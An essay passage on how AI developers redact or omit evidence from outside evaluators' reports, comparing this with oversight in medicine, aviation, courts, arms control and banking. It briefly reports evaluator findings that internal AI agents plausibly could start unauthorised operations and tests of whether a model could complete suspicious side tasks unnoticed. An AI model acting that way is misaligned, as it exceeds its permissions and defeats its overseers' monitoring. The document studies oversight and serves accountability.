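A company can also withhold evidence by never putting it in the report, which does not count as a redaction. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about the Opus 4.6 report, and some of the answers don't appear in the report. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for signs that they rewarded models for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. It also said that a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested.

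METR published both admissions. The second made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. Neither would help a competitor much, so there was little commercial reason to omit them. Anthropic may have left them out because they seemed too minor for a long report, which would be reasonable, but a company that wanted to look thorough would also leave them out. METR said it had not reviewed whether each of Anthropic's omissions was justified.

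A report with no redactions can disclose less of its evidence than a report with several. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of AI automating research had no redactions for METR to judge. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether that was appropriate.

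The same report is also the best evidence that METR can criticise a company it depends on. In its original review, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion on other grounds, such as its own tests of the model. It separately reviewed the changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report, but advised readers to consult the original review.

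### Silent exits and working relationships

Until a company in the Frontier Risk Report approved the first piece of its non-public information for publication, it could withdraw without outsiders knowing it had taken part. Since METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, a company could apparently read an unflattering report about itself and then withdraw. The four named companies stayed, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. If a company with unusually poor monitoring had left, the public report would make the industry look safer than it was.

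METR also let the companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. Companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those removals. The details might have made the claims more convincing to readers, so unmarked redactions can make an evaluator's case look weaker than it is.

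METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It said this affected the study's design and smaller decisions, such as setting a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out claims it can't solidly defend is good editing, provided it treats flattering claims the same way. Avoiding comparisons is worse for readers, because a customer or regulator might especially want to know which company monitors its agents worst.

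A reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is probably true while evaluations are voluntary. But METR still published the unfavourable conclusion that internal agents at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations, though not very robust ones. The relationships seem to have affected the supporting detail more than the main finding.

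### The November assessment

The redactions in the November 2026 assessment were much more extensive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had shared data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that this table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

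The published evidence supports a much less definite conclusion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't check that finding. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish.

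That would make the redactions material, because someone who saw only the published evidence could reasonably estimate a speed-up of 1.4, while someone who saw all of it might estimate 2. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they couldn't examine it because it was redacted.

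But Anthropic didn't stop METR from publishing the more worrying conclusion. A company trying to hide a dangerous speed-up would have wanted to remove the estimate and leave the tables. Anthropic may not have regarded the estimate as bad news, though, since the company was about to sell shares and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating.

### The public and private wording on a twofold speed-up

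METR's staff also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true number was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

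The difference between 1.97 and two matters mainly because two is a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when two conditions hold. First, its models' overall abilities must be improving, or it must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI and not, for instance, more computing power. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it.

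Anthropic's public wording in August fairly stated its best guess, but left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Neither trade secrets nor public safety seems to explain the omission. Rivals can't build a better model by learning that Anthropic doesn't know whether its speed-up is above or below two, and they already knew from the public version that the speed-up was significant. Anthropic may have just wanted a simple sentence, but the one it chose made the company look more safely below its threshold than it privately believed it was.

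This comes close to evasion, at least in its effect. But Anthropic gave METR the private version, and the missing sentence became public by November, apparently through METR's review of the August report. Anthropic could have removed the sentence from that review, because it had the right to redact non-public information.

### Anthropic's answer to Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White described the missing information as "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White declined to give the committee either the full report or the omitted passages,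 but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, calling it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

Anthropic had told METR only that the information could speed up other developers, a reason that could be commercial or protective. White explicitly named the commercial interest. The letter doesn't say that faster progress elsewhere would endanger anyone, although it mentions that Dario Amodei has called for companies to slow down.

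Byrne replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive information but pointing out that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a copy of the report on those terms by 11 December, and said the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic could reply that members or their staff might leak the report, and that a leak would be hard to undo. White didn't make that argument. The letter argued that rivals would benefit, which doesn't apply to a committee that keeps the report confidential.

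Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them because there would have been no assessment without them. He thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. METR could not have forced Anthropic to share the data, and the company might share less next time if it expected a subpoena. But Congress would have less need of a subpoena if companies gave legislators confidential copies when they asked.

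### Negotiations over publication rights

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to a summary in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

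The companies' reasons were commercial. They worried that published findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working in their offices could take what they learned to a rival. One of Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Restricting what evaluators publish does little to stop them from passing information to a company's rivals. A researcher can describe a training method in conversation even if the company has redacted it from the final report. Prohibiting evaluators from working for two companies at once would address that risk more directly, but it would make qualified evaluators, who are already few, harder to find. Having employees watch the evaluators would help a little, but it might keep staff from speaking frankly to them.

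Control over the text of a report does protect trade secrets, which companies have some right to keep. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. The November assessment is an obvious example, because test scores for an unreleased model show how fast the company is progressing, which is useful to competitors and is what METR was trying to measure.

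"Editorial independence" can therefore mean less than it seems to. An evaluator may be free to word its conclusions as it likes and still have the evidence for them redacted. Both companies could redact only confidential facts and say they kept their promises, but nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential.

### Redactions under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is stricter in some ways than these agreements. It applies to the documents it requires developers to publish, mainly large developers' safety frameworks and the transparency reports that accompany new frontier models. A developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify what it removes, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

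The word "necessary" makes this test strict as written. METR thought that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage in the Opus 4.6 report with little downside. If SB 53 governed that passage, Anthropic would have difficulty showing that removing all of it was necessary. METR's correction of a label could also matter, because information can be commercially sensitive without being a trade secret. In California, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A bad test result, for instance, might hurt sales without containing anything competitors could use.

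In other ways the law is lenient. It doesn't require the developer to weigh its trade secrets against the public's interest in the information, as METR's third criterion does. A developer can also keep its explanation vague by arguing that a fuller one would reveal the secret. Nobody has to approve a redaction before publication. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, so it should still exist if a dispute arises. But someone has to suspect a bad redaction before the attorney general can act on it, and readers can judge a redaction only by the developer's description of it.

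SB 53 also doesn't seem to cover redactions that a company makes to an evaluator's report. METR published the November assessment itself, and Anthropic's right to redact it came from their agreement. Anthropic therefore had no evident duty under the law to justify those redactions or show that they were necessary, even though they removed far more important evidence than the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report.

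### How often the reason was protective

In these disputes, AI companies have mostly given commercial reasons. The reasons can be counted only in the Opus 4.6 report, where four of the five redaction labels were commercial. Anthropic cited both misuse and commercial sensitivity for redactions in its 2025 sabotage report, but METR didn't count how many were made for each reason. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited quotations in the report on the Hugging Face attack. METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report gives no reasons for individual removals. The companies are evidently more willing to cite public safety when they withhold a model than when they redact a report about one.

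The November assessment is the most important and the hardest to classify, because Anthropic removed so much from it. A company has both commercial and protective reasons to hide information that would help rivals catch up. But some information, such as how Anthropic supervises the AI agents that do its research, would mainly help rivals make their models safer. A company worried only about safety would want rivals to have that information, but one protecting its competitive position might not.

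## How a protective mission affects those who cite it and those who hear it

A protective reason may persuade people who never see the evidence for it, and it may also change how the people who give it behave. Psychologists have studied both effects, but mostly in individuals doing short laboratory or online tasks. None of the experiments described here took place in an organisation refusing an outside review, so they can suggest how staff and listeners might think, but not how often an AI company withholds bad news.

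### Secrecy as a sign of quality

In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) gave that name to people's tendency to rate information as better when they believe it is secret. Their three experiments were all about American foreign policy.

In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and recommended whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians. They read one good fact and one bad fact about each politician. Some learned that the bad fact was classified and the good one public, and others learned the reverse. Support averaged 2.53 on a five-point scale when the bad fact was secret and 3.01 when the good one was, according to a magazine article reposted as *how secrecy can distort data* (2013).

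In the second, 56 students read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether to stop a sale of fighter jets. The researchers varied which paper appeared to be formerly secret. Students rated the National Security Council's paper 8 out of 11 when they thought it had been secret and 6.89 when they thought it had always been public. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives averages of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, a gap about half as large.

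The third experiment used a 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. People who thought it had been secret found it more accurate and useful. They also thought that the officials who relied on it had made wiser decisions, as the researchers explained in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*

These effects are modest. The gap in the first experiment is about an eighth of the scale's range, and the gaps in the second are smaller. At least two of the samples were small, and neither students nor online workers handle classified papers as part of their work. The second and third experiments support the first, but replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence. Relying on secrecy as a guide is also sometimes reasonable. As Richey notes in summarising the paper, secret information is sometimes better, and an investor's tip may be valuable only because few people have it.

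The participants could also read the information they were judging, whereas someone who faces a refusal can't. The third experiment is the most relevant to refusals, because it suggests that people trust a decision more when it rests on secret evidence. If so, a government that approved an AI model after classified tests might look more careful than one that published the same tests. A similar effect may partly explain why judges defer to security claims, though they also have legal reasons to do so.

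Secrets can also benefit the people who keep them. Swedish Defence University's *Secrets confer status online* (2026) describes David Bergman's research on people who gain status in their group by signaling that they know a secret without revealing it. An official or employee who enjoys that status has a personal reason to keep the secret, whether or not releasing it would hurt anyone.

### Redactions and suspicion

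Visible redactions seem to make people less trusting. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016) studied beliefs about TWA Flight 800, which exploded soon after leaving New York in 1996. Investigators blamed an explosion in the fuel tank, but some people believe a US Navy missile hit the plane and the government is covering it up.

The researchers divided 2,524 online participants into three groups. One read official documents supporting the fuel-tank explanation. Another read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space to look like redactions. The third read recipes. Everyone then answered questions measuring belief in the conspiracy on a scale from 1 to 6.

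| What participants read | Average belief in the conspiracy |
|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 |
| Documents without boxes | 2.32 |

The redaction boxes cancelled most of the reassurance the documents would otherwise have given. The two groups that read documents differed by only 0.15 standard deviations, but a second experiment found the same pattern. People inclined to believe in conspiracies did not react more strongly than others. The suspicion did not seem to come from the lack of a stated reason for the redactions, so a company may not be able to prevent it just by labelling each one with a reason.

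These results are consistent with the secrecy heuristic. Travers's participants could read everything that had supposedly been secret, while Nyhan and colleagues showed people documents about an alleged cover-up with visible gaps. An organisation might therefore gain authority by mentioning secret evidence but lose trust by showing readers where it removed some. That would be a bad incentive, since Anthropic marked the redactions in its sabotage reports and a company that silently left out the same passages would have avoided the suspicion.

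Listeners may also be more lenient towards an organisation with a good record. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* cites research in which people condemned someone less for a hit-and-run if they knew that the person had previously helped the homeless. In a study of company language, De and colleagues found AI companies presenting themselves as responsible stewards. Such companies might benefit from the same leniency, but the study did not test how readers respond.

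### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the idea that a good deed or a good cause makes later misconduct feel permitted. In an early experiment, people who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. The idea implies that employees at an AI company who work hard to make a model safe might feel entitled to leave an awkward result out of a report.

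For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni set up a firm, hired more than 1,500 people, and told some of them about its charitable giving. In the groups that heard about the giving, 24% more workers shirked their main duties. List and Momeni concluded that working for a generous firm had made people feel free to cheat it.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, doubt that this applies to ordinary firms. They point out that the main result in the working-paper version was statistically significant only when the firm said it was donating to UNICEF "on behalf of all workers" on the project. Workers may need to feel that the good deed is partly theirs. An AI company's safety researchers could easily feel that way, since they do the safety work themselves, but its accountants might not.

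The wider research on moral licensing has become less convincing as psychologists have checked it. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) estimated the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, about 62% of people who had done a good deed would behave worse than the average person who hadn't. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish positive results and not null ones. A 2019 reanalysis corrected for this in two ways and got estimates of 0.18 and −0.05, the second slightly in the opposite direction.

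Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, avoided the problem by running the experiments again. Students in a doctoral seminar repeated a random selection of published studies online, aiming for two and a half times as many participants, and ended up with 25 findings to compare. Licensing appeared in 73% of the originals but only 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the reverse, with people who had done something good then behaving better, and 72% showed no clear effect.

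In the most recent meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated the effect at 0.51 when someone explicitly observed the participants and −0.01 when nobody did. They argue that licensing depends on reputation, because people who have shown others that they are good have a reputation that can withstand a small lapse. This would preserve part of the theory and explain why licensing rarely appears online, where nobody is watching.

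Under this version of the theory, licensing would be more likely at an AI company than in an online task, because staff work in front of colleagues and the press watches the company. But the estimate for observed participants is based on only 11 results from 546 people, and its plausible range is zero to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues also excluded studies in which people took licence from someone else's good deed, so their result provides little evidence about employees who feel excused by the company's mission rather than by their own actions.

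The type of misconduct may matter too. Ferguson (2024) pooled 217 results and found that a good deed reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, not in those that measured a lack of good behaviour, such as giving less to charity. Hiding an unfavourable test result is closer to cheating, so licensing would be most likely to appear in acts of this kind. Even so, licensing is too uncertain for an evaluator to assume that a company with a strong safety mission is more likely to hide things.

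### Noble cause corruption

Researchers who study the police use the term noble cause corruption for breaking rules in pursuit of a good end. A detective who is sure that a suspect is a murderer might lie to a judge about how he found the gun. Unlike an officer who takes a bribe, he gains nothing personally and may believe he is protecting the next victim. An employee who misleads an auditor because he thinks a damaging report would make the public less safe is also acting for the sake of a cause. This makes noble cause corruption a closer parallel to his case than moral licensing, in which a past good deed excuses misconduct that may be unrelated to it.

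Surveys suggest that many police officers see a conflict between following rules and getting results. David Weisburd and colleagues surveyed 925 American officers for *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority* (2000). About 43% agreed that always following the rules is not compatible with getting the job done. About a quarter thought it was sometimes acceptable to use more force than the law allows on someone who has assaulted an officer. Around six in ten disagreed that officers always report serious criminal abuses of authority by their colleagues.

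The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how many of these officers broke rules or why. "Getting the job done" could mean catching a killer or finishing paperwork before a shift ends. An officer may protect a colleague out of loyalty or fear, with no thought for the public. To show that the mission causes rule-breaking, researchers would need to compare the conduct of officers who believe in it strongly with that of similar officers who don't.

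Individual cases can be just as ambiguous. Emmanuel Cabreja, the Baltimore detective who ignored a subpoena, might look like a case of noble cause corruption, but he may have been following the FBI's nondisclosure agreement as he understood it.

### Evidence that a mission encourages openness

A real mission could make an organisation more open. People who join because they care about safety may object when managers hide a danger, and a company that advertises its safety has more to lose if outsiders catch it lying.

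An experiment provides some support for the idea that a good cause makes employees more honest. Burbano and Chiles hired online workers to make five market-research calls each, leave voicemails and report what they had done. The workers didn't know that the researchers owned the phone numbers and could see which calls had taken place. Those who had read about the employer's social responsibility made 0.65 fewer false reports of calls on average. Signing an honour code had a similar effect (0.54 fewer). Neither reduced false claims for bonuses, so the good cause seems to have made people more honest about their effort but not about money.

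The researchers separately surveyed roughly 200 full-time employees about an imaginary employer. Information about the employer's good works made people less likely to say they would lie to it, but only if they believed it was really doing good. An AI company whose staff have grown cynical about its safety pledges might not get this benefit.

*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, the published version of the research, reports that workers behaved better when the employer communicated its values, but that this effect largely disappeared when they learned that it was monitoring them. This would be weak support for a company arguing against outside review on the grounds that evaluators in the office would weaken its employees' own sense of responsibility. The monitor in the experiment was the employer, and the workers lost the benefit of a message about values, which doesn't mean they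 behaved worse overall. Besides, an auditor mainly needs to know what the company has done, which can't be judged from staff morale.

All these workers were deciding whether to be honest with their employer. The same sense of obligation to an employer that stops someone from faking a phone call could lead them to hide a bad test result from an auditor. So the experiments are better evidence that a mission improves honesty inside an organisation than that it improves openness towards outsiders.

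In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with the public, regulators and independent experts. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. The letter is evidence that some people who worked on AI tried to hold their companies to a protective purpose, and that a company with a public mission to benefit humanity can still bind its employees to silence. OpenAI had done this through exit agreements, which it stopped enforcing only after the press reported them in May 2024.

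The effect of a reputation for safety is harder to predict. It gives a company a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong, but once a test has gone badly, the company has more to lose by admitting it than a rival that never promised much. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how likely the company thinks outsiders are to find out. Anthropic, which relies more heavily on its reputation for safety than its competitors do, outscored them on information sharing but heavily redacted METR's November assessment. One company's record can't show whether a safety reputation makes firms more open in general.

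Decisions at a company also differ from choices in an online task. Lawyers, managers and investors may influence a refusal, and they have weeks to consider it. A group can restrain a member who wants to hide something, or persuade a reluctant member that hiding it is right. A better test would compare what companies told the public with what outside evaluators later found in their private records, and check whether the companies that advertise safety most left out more or fewer unfavourable results. METR could begin with the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report, but four is a very small sample.

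## Ways to check secret material without publishing it

An organisation can let someone check its secret files without publishing them. Medicine, aviation, the courts, arms control and banking have done this for decades, and AI companies have begun to borrow their methods.

| Arrangement | Who sees the secret material | What the public gets | Who settles disputes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
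| Trial monitoring committee | A few outside experts | Results after the trial, if the company publishes them | The company, on the committee's advice | Someone leaks early results, or the company ignores the advice |
| Confidential aviation reports | NASA analysts | Reports without names | NASA | Pilots don't report, so nobody can count incidents |
| Judge's private inspection | The judge | A list of withheld documents and a ruling | The judge, then appeal courts | The agency leaves documents off the list |
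| Security-cleared advocate | The judge and a lawyer for the excluded person | The open part of the judgment | The judge | The lawyer can't ask the client about the evidence |
| Managed access to chemical sites | International inspectors | Very little; member countries get the findings | Member countries | No country asks for an inspection |
| Declassification appeals panel | Senior officials from several agencies | Documents the panel releases | The panel, then the president | Appeals wait for years |
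| Bank examination | Government examiners | Almost nothing | The regulator, then the courts | Examiners see a problem and act too late |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | A report with redactions | Anthropic | The company removes the evidence |

### Trial monitoring committees

While a drug trial is running, the company usually keeps interim results even from its own staff. A monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees how patients on each treatment are doing. At set points, it compares the results with limits the researchers chose before the trial began, and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. If the committee finds no problems, it tells the company only that the trial should continue.

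In December 2006 Pfizer ended a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, after the trial's monitoring committee reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in a comparison group of about the same size. Two days earlier, Pfizer's chief executive had praised the drug to investors.

A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave is a rare documented case in which publication did the harm that secrecy was supposed to prevent. In March 2015 the drug's maker, Orexigen, disclosed early results in which heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease were 41% less common with the drug. Those results covered only the first quarter of the expected events. By the halfway point the difference had shrunk to 12% and could easily have been chance. The researchers abandoned the trial after the disclosure, without establishing whether the drug was safe for the heart.

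A committee also needs someone outside the company to complain to. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large American trial. The monitoring committee had seen more recent and less favourable data, and it complained to both the company and a US government institute that had helped fund the trial. The institute made the complaint public within a day, and later that week AstraZeneca published a figure of 76%. The difference was small, but AstraZeneca would have been under less pressure to correct its figure if the committee had complained only to the company. Transluce can't take its findings on OpenAI's internal models to anyone outside the organisation.

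### Confidential aviation reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA's analysts read each report and sometimes phone the pilot with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and publish many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. The regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a penalty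 by reporting it within ten days.

The scheme publishes the hazards that pilots report but keeps their identities secret. Because reporting is voluntary, the database can't show whether near-misses are becoming more common. NASA had better evidence from a survey of about 24,000 pilots, but in 2007 it refused to give the results to the Associated Press, saying they could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt the airlines' business. After protests in Congress, it released an edited version on the last day of the year. NASA had good reason to protect the pilots' identities, but its concern for the airlines was a poor reason to withhold how often pilots made mistakes.

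Staff at AI companies could report dangerous behaviour by models through a scheme like this, but removing names would protect them less. There are so few frontier AI companies that readers could often guess which one a report described, and the company's managers could guess who wrote it.

### Private inspection by a judge

Someone who sues for a secret document has to argue about it without knowing what it contains. In 1973 a federal appeals court tried to reduce this disadvantage in *Vaughn v. Rosen*, in which a law professor sued for the government's reports on how agencies managed their staff. The court required the agency to itemise what it was withholding and give a specific legal reason for each part. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. The government's list of 30 withheld records on its AI testing framework works the same way.

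With an index, the person suing can challenge items one at a time, and the judge can decide which to read in private. Congress made clear in 1974 that judges may do this even with classified documents. But an index doesn't help with documents left off it. When Muslim groups in southern California sued the FBI for records about themselves, the judge, Cormac Carney, learned of additional documents only after ordering the FBI to show him its records in private. In 2011 he ruled that the government had misled the court. He agreed that the documents should stay secret, but the need for secrecy didn't justify deceiving him.

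A judge who reads documents alone usually hears only the agency's explanation of them. Since 1997 Britain has used special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who argue against the government on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see secret evidence. The advocate can talk freely with that person before reading the evidence, but afterwards needs permission to discuss the case with them. If a secret report places the person at a meeting in Leeds, the advocate can question the report's reliability but can't ask him where he was that day. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively.

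Advocates do catch errors. In 2006, an advocate who happened to act in two separate cases noticed that the government had given conflicting accounts of the same false passport. Neither excluded man could have found the discrepancy, and a judge hearing only one of the cases would probably have missed it too.

Like an advocate, METR can read Anthropic's secret evidence and argue that more of it should be public, but no judge rules on its arguments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but decides for itself whether a passage falls into a category it may redact.

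### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has rules for inspecting a site whose owner has real secrets to protect. Any member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The other country can't refuse, though three-quarters of the treaty's executive council can block a request they consider frivolous or abusive.

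Suppose inspectors suspect that a pesticide factory is making nerve agent. The factory may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers and insist that the inspectors test samples only for chemicals relevant to the treaty. But if the country gives them less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address their suspicion another way. For example, if the factory covers a reaction vessel to hide its design, it might let them swab the pipe leading out of it. The inspectors then report how much access they got as well as what they found.

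Inspectors have made routine visits to thousands of declared sites under the treaty, but no country is known to have demanded a challenge inspection in its first 28 years, so that procedure remains untested in a real dispute. An accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and one with good evidence may not want to reveal how it got that evidence.

The duty to offer an alternative would still be useful in AI, and a company could accept it by contract. When OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation, it excluded earlier records and offered nothing in their place. Under a rule like the treaty's, it would have had to try to address the investigators' concern about missed warning signs. It could have run their search on the earlier records and told them how many suspicious transcripts it found. The investigators would have learned more than they did, though they would have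 had to trust OpenAI to run the search honestly.

### The record of the declassification appeals panel

In the United States, a member of the public who asks an agency to declassify a document can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel if the agency refuses or takes too long to decide. The panel's members are senior officials from agencies including the State, Defense and Justice departments, and they can overrule the agency by majority vote. The agency can then appeal to the president.

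Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success?* (2017) gives the panel's totals for its first two decades, Secrecy News reports the results for 2012, and ISCAP (2019) published its own figures for two later years:

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 to September 2015 | Over 2,400 | About 29% | About 46% | About 25% |
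| 2012 | 163 | 39% | 53% | 8% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |

The panel therefore overturned the agency's decision at least in part for about three-quarters of the documents in its first two decades, and did so more often over time. According to an earlier total in FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, the panel released material from 64% of its first 1,195 documents, which implies a rate of around 86% for the roughly 1,200 that followed. The rate in 2019 was much lower, but those 88 documents came from only 24 appeals, so a few large appeals could account for the drop.

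These rates are striking because the people overruling the agencies also handle secrets professionally. But the rates don't show that three-quarters of all classified documents could safely be released. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of researchers dominates the appeals. They mostly want old records of historical interest, which are easier to release than a current list of informants, and experienced researchers presumably appeal when they expect to win. Agencies have often released the least sensitive documents before anyone appeals, which lowers the rate, but probably by less than the researchers' choices raise it. The rate for a random sample of secrets would therefore probably be lower.

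Outsiders can check the panel's decisions only when it releases something. The National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* explains that released documents go online, but that when the panel upholds an agency's decision, the public sees only a notice. The releases listed in the National Security Archive's *Interagency Panel Grants Archive Appeal, Also Releases 9/11 and Taiwan Documents* (2016) include CIA reports, written after the September 2001 attacks, that contained discredited information about Iraq's nuclear programmes. Those reports would have been embarrassing, but they might also have contained details about sources.

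The panel's main weakness is its slowness. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in fiscal year 2010 to 1,286 in 2019. At its 2019 pace, the panel would need more than fifty years to clear that backlog, even with no new appeals. AI evaluators would need much faster rulings, since a company may replace a model within months.

### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 and cited a precedent in banking. The comparison is accurate about where evaluators work and whom they can talk to, but not about what they can do if they find a problem.

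Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases regulators can close it. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), she said that an evaluator whom the company chooses, restricts and can ignore looks a lot like an internal compliance department. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto but argued that they can still record risks the developer missed and force it to make an informed decision before release.

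Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and it isn't independent enough. As evidence of the last point, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, but readers can't tell whether they have softened its criticism.

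METR has more freedom than a bank examiner because it can publish conclusions the company dislikes. Bank examiners' findings are confidential by law, and a bank may not reveal its own ratings. This secrecy is partly meant to protect banks, since news of a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and destroy a bank that might have recovered.

This arrangement didn't prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested much of the new money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors identified weaknesses in how it managed that risk, but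 they didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk when it failed.

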